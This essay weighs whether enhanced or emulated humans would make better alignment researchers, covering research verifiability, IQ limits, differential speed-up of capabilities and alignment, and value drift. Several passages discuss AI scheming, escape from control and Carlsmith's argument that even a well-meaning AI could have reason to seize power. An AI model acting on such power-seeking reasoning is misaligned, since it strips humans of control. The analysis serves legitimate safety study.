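# Would cognitively enhanced or emulated humans make better alignment researchers?

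## The proposed researchers and what would make them better

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its makers, or humanity, want. Some people who work on it doubt that today's researchers can solve it for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. They propose to produce more capable researchers first. Their proposed methods range from drugs and gene editing to brain emulation, in which a computer program copies a particular brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has yet made an enhanced or emulated alignment researcher. The case for trying depends on what alignment research requires and on whether a shortage of human intelligence is what holds it back.

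### Why the work may exceed present researchers

Alignment research is technical and conceptual work on how to align AI systems, especially systems smarter than people. Much of it resembles other experimental science. Researchers write code, test models for honesty, provoke them into bad behaviour, and examine their internals for signs of what they are computing. Capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, uses many of the same skills, but its progress is usually easier to measure because researchers can check whether a new model does better on a benchmark.

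In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. People can check the easiest kind by seeing whether a number goes up. In normal science, experiments and proofs settle most disputes. Conceptual research offers neither, so people have to judge it by "just thinking about it", as they judge philosophy or predictions about the distant future. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a much weaker record of agreement and clear progress in conceptual research. A lot of alignment research counts as normal science, and Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about that part, but some of it is conceptual.

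The conceptual part is hard to avoid because the final judgement depends on it. Before a developer releases a new system, somebody has to estimate how likely the system is to be scheming, that is, covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Nobody can safely test this by giving the system a chance to do serious harm. As Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, explain in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, researchers must measure stand-ins, such as behaviour in honesty tests, and judge how far the results carry over. They must also combine the results. If ten experiments share one mistaken assumption, they can all be reassuring for the same reason, and an assessor who treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident, even if every experimenter did careful work. Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy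 tasks", tasks that lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They warn against handing the work to AI agents, whose mistakes they expect people to find harder to spot, but their argument starts from this flaw in human judgement.

Other sciences survive poor judgement because later experiments expose it. Nineteenth-century physicists lost time to a widespread belief in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves, but they dropped it after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. If researchers wrongly judged a superintelligence safe, its makers could release it before anyone found the error, and if it then escaped human control there might be no second attempt. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancing human intelligence and publishes under the name tsvibt, calls this a one-shot problem in *HIA and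 X-risk part 1* (2025). He concludes that it requires theory and foresight, since researchers cannot learn by trying everything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further. They are the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment for two decades. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that alignment is solvable in principle but that humans are nowhere close to solving it. The second claim is an opinion on which experts disagree. A review of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists the difficulty of alignment as one of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled.

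Progress so far may have been slow because researchers share too many assumptions, rather than because they lack intelligence. In the discussion under MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, one reader guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever formed an original approach to the problem, many of them starting from similar assumptions. The same reader drew a parallel with the aether in physics. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had ample intelligence and many of the key ideas of special relativity, but they never took the last step because they would not give up their old notions of space and time. If alignment is stuck in the same way, more people with different starting points might help as much as cleverer people.

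### Four kinds of researcher

Intelligence enhancement is any method that makes a living person, or a person yet to be born, better at solving hard cognitive problems. The four kinds of proposed researcher are enhanced living people, enhanced people yet to be born, emulated humans, and people who use AI as a thinking aid.

| Researcher | What changes | How soon it could act | Copying and speed-up |
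|---|---|---|---|
| Altered adult | A living brain, through drugs, implants or gene editing | Drugs now, with modest effects at best; strong methods do not exist yet | Neither |
| Person born from a selected or edited embryo | The genes a person starts life with | Two decades or more after the method works | Neither |
| Emulated human | The medium: software in place of brain tissue | Unknown; nobody has emulated a human brain | Both |
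| Human thinking with AI | The tools; the brain stays as it was | Now | The AI's share of the work only |

An enhanced adult would already be trained. Someone who has spent fifteen years on alignment could take a treatment and return to the same problem. With embryo methods, the child has to grow up and then learn the field. Yet in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), tsvibt expects embryo methods to be the ones that succeed, and dismisses most of what is available to adults today, including stimulant drugs, brain training and better sleep, as too weak to matter for this purpose.

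Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes scanning a brain, loading the result into a computer and then enhancing it. Unlike the biological methods, the first two steps would not make a researcher cleverer, because a perfect copy is exactly as good as the original. But as Carlsmith points out, a computer could run emulations very fast and in large numbers, which no biological brain allows. Making the copies cleverer would take further discoveries about what makes a brain clever.

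A human thinking with AI still directs the work and judges the result. An automated alignment researcher, by contrast, is an AI system that does alignment research at least as well as the best humans. Carlsmith would put the main effort into building such systems safely, and keep enhanced humans in reserve in case people can't build one or even a good one can't finish the work. Yudkowsky and Soares would put enhanced humans first. They argue that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers can't would be clever enough to be dangerous, and that people would have no reliable way to check its proposals. Enhancing humans would take years or decades, so they combine it with a pause, an enforced halt to the development of more powerful AI.

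### Three tests of a better researcher

"Better" covers several abilities, and improving one need not improve the others. An enhanced or emulated researcher would have to pass three tests to be worth waiting for.

One way researchers could be better is by solving problems that present researchers cannot solve, or cannot solve in the time available. Greater speed is enough if a problem only takes a long time, but it does not help if the solution needs a step the researcher would never think of. Benson-Tilsen lists philosophical problem-solving, creativity, memory, taste and judgement among the things the work needs, which suggests that many different abilities could be in short supply.

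The proposed researchers might also be better at recognising when their own solutions are wrong, an advantage Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise. They argue that a researcher's belief in having solved alignment is currently poor evidence that the solution works, and they compare the field to alchemy, where people could not tell whether they had found how to make gold or only felt that they had. They hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein would notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting their ideas to succeed when they won't.

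A little arithmetic shows why this ability deserves a test of its own. Let *p* be the share of a researcher's proposals that are right, and *f* the share of the wrong ones that nevertheless convince their author. If the author always recognises a right proposal, the chance that a convincing proposal is right equals

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose that 10 proposals in 100 are right and that their author is convinced by those 10 and by half of the 90 wrong ones. The author then believes 55 proposals, of which 18 per cent are right. If 30 proposals were right instead of 10, that figure would rise to 46 per cent. If only 10 were right but the author were convinced by one in twenty of the wrong ones instead of half, it would rise to 69 per cent. Where a single wrong release could be fatal, sharper self-criticism may therefore matter more than greater inventiveness. Enhancement could also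 make an author believe more wrong proposals, since a cleverer person can build a more persuasive case for a mistake. Benson-Tilsen, who favours enhancement, accepts that very intelligent people can talk themselves into false beliefs.

The remaining test is whether researchers keep the values they started with. Value drift is a change in what a mind cares about that its earlier self would not endorse. A nurse might move into hospital management to get patients better care, but ten years later care mainly about the budget and the next promotion. This is value drift because the younger nurse would be dismayed by the change. If the manager had only learned that patients do better with shorter stays, a belief would have changed but not the aim, and the younger nurse would have no objection.

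Value drift matters more in an alignment researcher than in a hospital manager. A brilliant researcher whose values had shifted could succeed at the technical task and align a superintelligence to the wrong thing. Advocates reply that humans, unlike machines, come with broadly suitable values, but they do not claim that intelligence alone produces those values. MIRI's founders did once assume that greater intelligence brings greater morality, so they set up the institute in 2000 to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

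### The IQ scale and its limits

Advocates usually state the size of an enhancement in IQ points. Test makers set the average score in a population at 100 and the standard deviation (SD), the unit of spread, at 15 points. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, they thin out quickly towards the top:

| IQ above | Distance from the average | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 SD | 1 in 6 |
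| 130 | 2 SD | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 SD | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 SD | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 SD | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | 6 SD | 1 in a billion |

On this curve, about eight people now alive would score above 190. Benson-Tilsen wants many people at 7 SD, or IQ 205, a level so rare that fewer than one such person would be expected among all the humans who have ever lived. Most proposals are more modest. Strong enhancement means a gain of roughly 30 to 50 points or more, which would take an average person to a level between 1 in 44 and 1 in 2,300. The same gain would take a researcher who starts at 145 to between 175 and 195, so the result depends on who is enhanced as well as on the size of the gain.

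The upper rows of the curve are based more on assumption than observation. An IQ score is a person's rank in a comparison group, converted to a number. A test's publisher finds the ranks by giving the test to a sample of the public, which was 2,200 people for the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, one of the standard tests. A group of that size most likely contains nobody at 4 SD, so there is no one to compare a very high scorer with. Two people who answer every question correctly also get the same score however much they differ, and near the top one lucky guess can move a score by several points. The Wechsler scale stops at 160. Scores beyond about 4 SD are therefore barely measurable, and a figure such as "IQ 190" extends the curve past the range anyone has checked.

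IQ also measures mostly the first of the abilities that matter here, solving harder problems, and only part of that ability. IQ test questions are short and have known answers. Benson-Tilsen calls IQ a very imperfect but sufficient stand-in for problem-solving ability. It may be sufficient for choosing among genetic variants, but a high score does not show that someone can spot the flaw in their own theory after working on it for three years, and it does not measure what they care about.

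### How the idea developed

The idea is older than the present AI industry. In 1993 the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge named the amplification of human intelligence as one route to greater-than-human minds. In 2004 Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, urged MIRI's predecessor to study it, as Dai (2025) recalls in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. By 2009 contributors to LessWrong, a discussion forum with close ties to MIRI, were arguing over whether smarter people would raise or lower the risk of human extinction. Carl Shulman was by then discussing "iterated embryo selection", which would compress several generations of selection into laboratory work. Verdoux (2010), in *Risk Mysterianism and Cognitive Boosters*, took the hopeful side in an academic journal. In 2011 Dai proposed on LessWrong that people should try to delay AI until cloning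 or embryo selection had produced adult researchers with IQs of 180 and above. MIRI's executive director replied in 2013, but MIRI was then set on solving the problem directly, with the people it had. Dai suspects that Yudkowsky's optimism about that plan drew attention away from enhancement, but admits to having no direct evidence. Another participant remembers people assuming that MIRI was already handling enhancement.

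In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". The main change in the strategy MIRI published in January 2024 was a turn to policy and public communication, which its *April 2024 Newsletter* confirmed as the top priority. In the footnotes, MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky believed humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should instead pursue enhancement, for example through emulation, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. MIRI added that its staff had differing hopes for technical research. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book includes *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page where they invite biologists, investors and regulators to get in touch and point them to work on embryo selection, gene editing in adults and brain–computer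 interfaces. There and elsewhere in the supplement, they describe enhancement as the most promising of several options they would like to see explored, and say they remain very uncertain whether it would work.

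## Arguments that more intelligent people could solve alignment

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment has a solution, but that today's researchers cannot reliably tell it from a false one. They argue that people somewhat more capable than the greatest scientists might be able to do so. Benson-Tilsen makes the broader claim that a smarter population would be less likely to destroy itself with AI, regardless of who does the technical work, but has also published a long list of reasons to doubt this.

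### Whether slightly cleverer people could reach a solution

Yudkowsky and Soares offer no proof that alignment can be solved, and nobody has stated the problem precisely enough to make a proof possible. They also warn that humanity may face problems that are too hard for the best scientists, or too hard to solve in the time available. They use this to explain why present researchers may fail, but it applies to enhanced researchers too. A modest enhancement makes the difference only if alignment is too hard for the best people alive but not for people slightly more capable. If it is easier than that, ordinary researchers could solve it with more time, and if it is harder, enhanced researchers would also fail.

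Nobody knows whether alignment is a problem that more intelligent people could solve but current researchers could not. The history of science gives some reason to doubt that it is. Many problems that defeated the best scientists of one century were solved in the next by people who were no more intelligent, but who had better instruments and more theory to start from.

### From more ability to better judgement

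The most important part of the argument is about self-criticism. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans in general have too little shrewdness, care and self-awareness, and that this is why alchemists deceived themselves and why scientists still cling to favourite theories until repeated failures force them to let go. Since no law of nature requires this shortage, they expect that better minds could overcome it.

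Alchemy is an awkward example for Yudkowsky and Soares, because chemists left it behind without becoming more intelligent. They weighed their materials, published their methods and repeated each other's experiments. Isaac Newton, whose ability few people have matched, spent decades on alchemy. If better methods turned alchemy into chemistry, they might help alignment too. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the chemists' methods depended on trial and error, which researchers cannot safely use with a superintelligence.

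Their example of someone who managed with fewer failures is Einstein. He worked out general relativity, his theory of gravity, from slight evidence, decades before anyone could compare a clock on a satellite with one on the ground. This shows that a person can find a right answer mainly by thinking, but not that Einstein could tell his right answers from his wrong ones. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published equations for gravity that were wrong. Einstein defended them for about two years, and even devised an argument against equations of the kind he later adopted, before correcting himself late in 1915. If an alignment researcher held a mistaken belief for that long, somebody could build the AI in the meantime.

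People are well calibrated if their confidence matches their results, so that about 80 per cent of the things they call 80 per cent likely turn out to be true. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced researchers would at least be well calibrated, so that they would still make plenty of mistakes but would not be systematically overconfident in unfamiliar fields. They also have the much stronger hope that these researchers would succeed whenever they expected to. Calibration alone would not be enough, because researchers also have to be able to tell right proposals from wrong ones. If one proposal in ten is right, a researcher who gives every proposal a 10 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but no help, because none of the proposals is safe to act on.

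How reliably they must tell right proposals from wrong ones depends on how much risk is acceptable. In the earlier example, 10 proposals in 100 are right and the author recognises all 10. For a convincing proposal to have a 99 per cent chance of being right, the author can fall for only about one wrong proposal in 890. A person who falls for half of the wrong proposals would have to become about 450 times less likely to accept one. Psychologists have measured how ability relates to some common biases, but nobody has measured it at this level or on problems like this one.

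There are reasons to expect greater intelligence to help somewhat. A mathematician who is good at finding proofs is usually good at finding gaps in them, and a more intelligent person can keep more rival explanations in mind and think of more ways for a plan to fail. But more intelligent people also tend to take on harder problems, so they may work as close to the limit of their ability as anyone else. People also learn calibration from results, as weather forecasters do when they see whether it rained, but alignment researchers might have to judge a superintelligence without ever having seen one.

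Philosophy is the nearest existing comparison, since philosophers also judge arguments that no experiment can settle. Dai observes that philosophers who have read the same literature can disagree sharply about the right conclusion. They can't all be right, so many of them are confidently wrong despite their ability and training. Dai's observation covers only people within the present human range of ability, but it is a reason not to assume that able people's judgements converge on the truth.

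*HIA and X-risk part 2* (Benson-Tilsen, 2026) lists several traits that alignment research may need and that depend less on IQ than technical problem-solving does, including the humility to find flaws in one's own reasoning. If that is correct, raising IQ would improve the ability Yudkowsky and Soares most want in researchers less than it would improve technical problem-solving. They could define a sufficiently enhanced researcher as one who no longer makes such mistakes, but that definition wouldn't identify a treatment that produces such a person or show that one exists.

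### Whether a cleverer population would be safer

In the first of the two articles, published in November 2025, Benson-Tilsen says that deference to Yudkowsky is one reason for favouring enhancement, so their views should not be counted as independent support for it. Benson-Tilsen's other arguments can be judged separately, beginning with one borrowed from moral philosophy.

In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test as a check on status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are merely because they are that way. If someone says that raising a certain quantity would have bad results, the test is to ask whether lowering it would have good results. If they say no, they are claiming that the present level is about the best one, and they should explain why. The test only shifts the burden of proof to them, and they may be able to meet it. For instance,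 evolution may have tuned the level, or the change may be too costly or risky.

Benson-Tilsen argues that raising human intelligence would probably reduce the risk of human extinction, because lowering it would not, and the present level is unlikely to be the best one for avoiding extinction. Benson-Tilsen adds that this is not really a proof.

The first line is the weakest if the risk comes from AI. A population not intelligent enough to design computer chips would face no danger from superintelligence, and one slightly less intelligent than ours might take much longer to build it. Less intelligence might still be bad overall, because that population would also be worse at handling plagues and asteroids, but it isn't obvious that it would increase the risk from AI.

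Benson-Tilsen's second article (January 2026) gives another answer to the reversal test. Schools, laws and regulators have adapted to people as they are now, so a sudden change in intelligence could upset that balance, and countries or social groups might quarrel over enhancement and neglect AI. This meets Bostrom and Ord's standard for a good answer because it gives a reason why a change in either direction could do harm. However, the argument is much weaker against slow change.

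Another argument for enhancement is that good outcomes are narrow targets. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon must know where to cut, how deep, and what to do afterwards. Benson-Tilsen argues that, similarly, building an AI that does good takes more understanding than building one that causes havoc. If good outcomes need more ideas, a greater supply of ideas should favour them.

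Benson-Tilsen thinks the one-shot nature of alignment strengthens this argument. People trying to build a powerful AI can fail many times and learn from each failure, so they depend less on theory than alignment researchers do and should gain less from being better at theorising. The weakness of this argument is that more intelligent people may choose to work on building powerful AI even if alignment needs their ideas more.

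Benson-Tilsen also expects enhancement to weaken the motive for building superintelligence, which people want partly for cures, cheap energy and new technology. If millions of unusually able people were already curing diseases, governments and the public would have less reason to risk building superintelligence, and AI companies would find their work harder to justify. Benson-Tilsen also supposes that a richer and calmer society would watch AI developers more closely and treat clever children better, so fewer of those children would grow up wanting to overturn the world. Benson-Tilsen is openly guessing about this last effect, and says the share of clever people whom a bad childhood pushes towards capabilities research could be 4 per cent or 40 per cent.

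Abundance would not remove every motive to build superintelligence. In the discussion under Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* (2026), a post proposing enhancement as a cause for philanthropists, Riccardo Zucco doubted that society would give up superintelligence if it could get there first. Benson-Tilsen replied that this was quite uncertain, and that somebody should study why people pursue the technology and what would make them stop. Companies want profit and governments want a military lead, and better medicine would not change either. A richer society could also afford more computer chips.

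Cleverer AI developers might choose to stop developing AI. Benson-Tilsen compares them with people who understood exponential growth and so were afraid of a pandemic as soon as they saw its first thousand cases. Benson-Tilsen thinks that people find it harder to deceive themselves about a danger as it becomes more concrete, and that greater understanding makes distant dangers concrete. Developers would also find it harder to dismiss warnings from a large group of people who were plainly cleverer and better informed than they were. This assumes that the danger is as great as Benson-Tilsen believes, because if it is smaller, cleverer developers would see that and carry on.

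### Which research would speed up more

Enhanced people would not all work on alignment, so their effect depends largely on how much they would speed up each kind of work. *HIA and X-risk part 2* describes what limits several kinds. It distinguishes scaling up proven AI methods, which takes huge amounts of computing, from "blue-sky" capabilities research, which looks for new principles and needs little equipment.

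| Work | What holds it back | Direct gain from cleverer people |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-sky capabilities research | Difficult ideas | Large |
| Scaling up proven AI methods | Mainly money and computing power | Smaller, but high pay attracts recruits |
| Alignment research | Difficult ideas, patience, humility, caution | Large from a few extremely able people, small from many fairly able ones |
| Regulating AI | Explaining, negotiating, resisting lobbyists | Small |

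Capabilities researchers have several advantages over alignment researchers in turning intelligence into progress. They can try an idea and see whether the system improves. One success often leads to others, because a new training method may work with many kinds of models and datasets. They can also borrow from neighbouring fields, since faster chips and better algorithms help people build any powerful mind but rarely help make it safe. Large numbers of people can therefore work in parallel on different projects.

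Alignment researchers often make progress by learning why an approach can't work. Benson-Tilsen tentatively compares this with P versus NP, an open problem in computer science for which theorists have proved that whole families of approaches must fail. A newcomer who doesn't first learn most of these results will probably try an approach already known to fail. If alignment is like this, researchers have to make one finding before they can make the next, and extra researchers tend to duplicate each other's work.

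Even an equal speed-up might not help. Suppose alignment needs 60 more years of work at the present pace and dangerous superintelligence needs 20. If enhancement doubles both speeds, alignment takes 30 years and superintelligence 10. Alignment still comes too late, and regulators have lost half their time. In general, if alignment needs *A* years and superintelligence *C* years, and enhancement multiplies their speeds by *a* and *c*, alignment comes first only when

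*a* / *c* > *A* / *C*.

In this example, enhancement would have to speed up alignment more than three times as much as capabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by requiring a pause first. If nobody is working on more powerful AI, any speed-up of alignment is a gain.

An enhancement also speeds up only part of a researcher's work. Suppose technical problem-solving makes up half of alignment research and four-fifths of capabilities research, and enhanced people do that part ten times faster. Alignment research would then go 1.8 times faster and capabilities research 3.6 times faster. If the shares were swapped, perhaps because capabilities researchers spend much of their time waiting for computations to finish, alignment would gain more. Nobody has measured these shares for either field.

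Dai finds it plausible that AI could speed up philosophy and strategy much more than science, because philosophers and strategists don't have to wait for experimental results, as scientists often do. For the same reason, faster or more capable human thinkers could speed up conceptual work more than experimental work. Dai has also argued the opposite about AI, because training an AI system well requires plentiful examples or quick feedback, which philosophy lacks. People learn somewhat differently, but they also find it hard to improve at a task when nobody can tell them whether they got it right.

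Benson-Tilsen set out to list any argument that could conceivably show enhancement to be harmful. Benson-Tilsen does not believe all of them but finds that some give "real pause". The argument that capabilities would gain more than alignment is among the more persuasive, because it rests on features of the two fields that researchers can already see, such as quick feedback. No one knows how large the difference would be.

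### Enhancement for everyone

Both articles deal with enhancement that is open to all. Benson-Tilsen thinks limiting it to people of good character would be impractical and hard to defend, especially for embryo methods, since parents already use embryo screening to lower the risk of disease. Advocates of open access also have a harder case to make, because the benefits must outweigh any harm from what else enhanced people choose to do.

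Yudkowsky and Soares picture a narrower program, in which visibly altruistic people slowly become more intelligent and work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. Much of the expected benefit comes from choosing those people and organising them well, but with open access, nobody would select who is enhanced. An ordinary enhanced child would grow up hearing both warnings about AI and how much AI companies pay. Society rewards capabilities research far more than work whose benefits are distant and shared by everybody.

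Wide access to enhancement also has an advantage, because the majority who want AI restrained would become more capable along with any reckless minority. Benson-Tilsen argues that if only a few people had enhancement, such a minority could capture it and escape everyone else's control. But the second article suggests that regulators might gain less than the people they regulate. Past some point, developers might be able to evade regulation, much as some people evade taxes or copy films illegally.

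Enhancement could also make people more capable without making them wiser. Benson-Tilsen asks readers to imagine a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. Raising IQ without raising wisdom might be similarly disastrous for a civilisation that already handles dangerous technology badly. One reader called this the strongest argument against enhancement, and pointed out that no wisdom test exists to guide anyone who wants to raise wisdom instead.

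Benson-Tilsen answers that wisdom and judgement are themselves difficult mental tasks, so more intelligence should help with them. The analogy with strength does exaggerate how separate intelligence and wisdom are, since people use intelligence to foresee consequences, whereas strength has nothing to do with self-control. But a little help may not be enough, because if power grows faster than wisdom, the gap between them widens even as both improve.

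### Able people who ignore the risk

One commenter under *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that about 11 million people have IQs above 145, and said that nearly all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are making no attempt to address the danger from AI. Ten years ago they might never have thought about it, but the commenter argued that this is no longer an excuse. The commenter concluded that intelligence adds surprisingly little to strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and what to do about them. If so, enhanced people might create new strategic problems faster than they solved old ones.

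The figure of 11 million assumes that the world's average IQ is 100, so that one in 740 of about 8.2 billion people scores at least 145. Benson-Tilsen replied that test makers set the average of 100 in rich, healthy countries, and that 90 might be a better rough figure for the world. A score of 145 is then 3.67 SD above the average instead of 3, and the count falls to about 1 million, because the number of people drops so quickly at higher scores. The commenter then tried estimates by region, which gave totals of roughly 6 to 7.5 million. These depended heavily on the average assumed for China, where Benson-Tilsen suspected that testers had sampled mostly from the richest cities.

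The objection holds on any of these counts, since even a million people ignoring a danger is a great many. But a low rate among very able people does not show that intelligence makes no difference, because the rate among everyone else may be far lower. Suppose that 1,000 people work seriously on the risk and that half of them have IQs above 145. On the higher count, one in 22,000 very able people would work on it, compared with one in 16 million of everyone else, making the very able over 700 times as likely to do so. Schooling, wealth and living near the right universities would explain part of this difference.

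By the same figures, a general rise in intelligence might do little by itself. At a rate of one in 22,000, another million people with IQs above 145 would add about 45 people working on the risk. Many more would probably join AI companies, which have far more jobs to offer. The commenter has good reason to say that intelligence is far from enough.

Benson-Tilsen guesses in reply that strategic competence requires both intelligence and high levels of other traits that nobody has yet identified. The same may be true of solving deep philosophical problems, understanding people very different from oneself, and organising large groups. More intelligence still helps a lot in someone who has the other traits. It can also make up for missing ones, but inefficiently. For example, a clever person without a gift for understanding others can learn to do it with a lot of effort.

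If the traits are rare and independent of IQ, very few people will combine them with extreme intelligence. Suppose one person in 1,000 has them. On the normal curve, about 2,300 people alive today would score above 175, and only two or three of those would also have the other traits. If a million enhanced people reached that level, about 1,000 would have the traits. This is an argument for enhancement, but also for choosing carefully whom to enhance. A treatment for adults could be given to people who had already shown good judgement, whereas parents choosing an embryo would not know whether the child would have it. Benson-Tilsen accepts part of this, and concludes that it would be very valuable to learn how to influence the other traits too, for example through good parenting.

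Alternatively, the able people who ignore AI may have judged correctly that they can't do much about it. A commenter on *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, a 2026 LessWrong post, thinks that plenty of people already see that building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack a way to coordinate the world. Raising their IQs would not directly give them one.

### Time, money and institutions

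Some of the benefits of enhancement might be easier to get in other ways, of which allowing more time is the least controversial. Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, criticises early AI safety researchers for neglecting the possibility that nobody can solve alignment soon enough without a long pause. Dai also favours enhancement, so the two proposals are compatible. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that greater intelligence would not remove the need for time, since they expect even a large number of enhanced researchers to need years or decades.

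Opinions differ more about whether extra money would help alignment research. Benson-Tilsen spent about ten years in the field, much of it at MIRI, and concluded that extra resources barely help it now, a view Benson-Tilsen calls controversial. On this view, the next dollar should go towards a global ban on developing superintelligence, or towards enhancement. Zucco thought it more practical to fund alignment directly than to create cleverer people who might then work on it. Benson-Tilsen's experience deserves weight, but it comes largely from an institute that took a theoretical approach and later judged its own main research push a failure. Money may do more for experimental research, where it can buy computing time and allow more tests. Benson-Tilsen is also unsure that enhanced people would help mainly by solving alignment, since they might find some other way to make the world safe.

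Better institutions could supply some of the missing self-criticism. Suppose ten reviewers each accept every right proposal and half of the wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent. All ten will then accept only about one wrong proposal in 1,000, which meets the standard of one in 890 without anyone becoming more intelligent. But it is hard to ensure that their mistakes are independent, just as it is with experiments that share a mistaken assumption. This problem could be worse among enhanced people. *HIA and X-risk part 2* raises the possibility that the first large group of them would form a close community, make the same errors and check one another less, while everyone else trusted them too much.

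*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* points out that presidents are powerful because millions of people accept their authority, and seldom because they out-think everyone else. This distinction matters a great deal for halting AI development or making companies adopt a safe design, but little for a technical problem that a small team could solve on paper. The essay also notes that IQ predicts a person's income only modestly, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does, which it attributes to clever people benefiting those around them. If so, raising the average could do more good than producing a few geniuses. But the correlation is weak evidence for this, since rich countries also have better schools and healthier children, and both raise test scores.

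Benson-Tilsen replies to such proposals that designing a better institution, or persuading the world to leave a technology alone for a century, is also a very hard problem that needs brainpower. This is a fair point about design, but persuasion depends on voters and officials, most of whom would not be enhanced and would take as long as ever to decide.

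## Arguments about whether enhanced people would keep human values

An enhanced researcher with the wrong values could be dangerous, but Yudkowsky and Soares think people can manage this risk. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AIs do not. Carlsmith also counts human motives as an advantage, but doubts that they would make a very capable person safe.

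### The case for "pre-aligned" humans

An enhanced person would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as everyone else, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that the most intelligent people already share everyone else's basic sympathies. A treatment that improved only reasoning would start with someone who already disliked cruelty and cared about friends and family, whereas AI developers have to produce such concern in a system that starts without it.

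People can also read one another's motives fairly easily. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that people use their own brains to predict what others feel. Someone who sees a stranger stub a toe knows that it hurts, because it would hurt them too. An AI has no toes or pain nerves, so it has to learn about people from scratch, as something unlike itself. An enhanced researcher's colleagues could still use their own brains this way, which would help them notice if something had gone wrong.

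Even ordinary people have a limited ability to judge one another's honesty. In 2006, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined about 200 reports on lie detection and found that people distinguished lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Most of those people were judging strangers, and colleagues of many years might do better. But an enhanced researcher would probably understand their colleagues better than their colleagues understood them, which would make it easier for the researcher to deceive them.

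Yudkowsky and Soares want only a modest enhancement. A mind that grew millions of times larger might struggle to keep its character, but their researchers would need only enough ability to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. Raising the intelligence of the altruists chosen for enhancement slowly would also give others time to notice any change in their character.

Choosing kind people would reduce the risk but not remove it. If 5 in 100 candidates would abuse great power, and the selectors rejected four-fifths of them along with one-fifth of the trustworthy candidates, about 1.3 per cent of the people they accepted would still abuse power. A team of 50 would then have a nearly even chance of including at least one such person. The selectors would also be judging candidates by how they behaved when they had little power to abuse.

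*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a post about building AI with something like human social instincts, gives another reason for hope. It argues that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like minds probably can too, and that if humans can't, there is no hope either way. By this reasoning, enhanced people would only need values about as good as those of the people who would otherwise be in charge. However, humanity has got this far with billions of people restraining one another, so its record is weak evidence of what a few people would do without that restraint.

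### Carlsmith's objections

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith counts a brain emulation as human labour only if the copying preserves the person's motives, and otherwise counts it as AI. He says other enhancement methods would be much less useful if they warped human values too much. So on his account, someone has to check that the values survived, because the method doesn't guarantee it. His footnotes explain why a person might be unsafe even if their values did survive.

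Power is useful for nearly any long-term goal. A doctor who wants to end malaria could do more with control of a government's budget, and more still with control of every government. AI researchers expect advanced AI to seek power for this reason whatever its goals are, and Carlsmith thinks the argument applies with similar force to human-like motives. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he argues that even an AI with exactly the right long-term values would have reason to take over the world. Humans would then lose control of the future, even if it went well.

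In that essay he says an AI's incentive to go rogue depends on how content it is with its best permitted option, how strongly it objects to the means of seizing power, how much it fears a failed attempt, and how much it wants the power. Much the same is true of people. Enhancement would weaken the fear of failure, because a more capable person is more likely to succeed. Choosing altruists might strengthen the desire for power, because someone who cares about strangers sees more good they could do with it. Since not all altruists refuse to lie or use force for a good cause, a programme would also need to select people who do.

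Carlsmith's next objection is that people feel safe around each other largely because no individual has the option of taking over. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and money, and faces rivals, courts and old age. History gives no reason to think that people routinely turn down absolute power when they could easily get it. People still admire George Washington for resigning his command in 1783, partly because it was so unusual.

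Issawiki's *Human safety problem*, an AI safety wiki entry, compares this with a known fault in AI systems. A cleaning robot trained in a factory may behave dangerously in an office, which is unlike anything in its training. The entry quotes Dai's suggestion of thinking of a human as "a really badly designed AI" that has passed tests only in a narrow range of situations. It also quotes a more pessimistic view that human friendliness is largely a means of cooperating with people of similar power and often breaks down when someone becomes much more powerful. If so, kindness among equals is poor evidence of how a person would treat people who could no longer resist.

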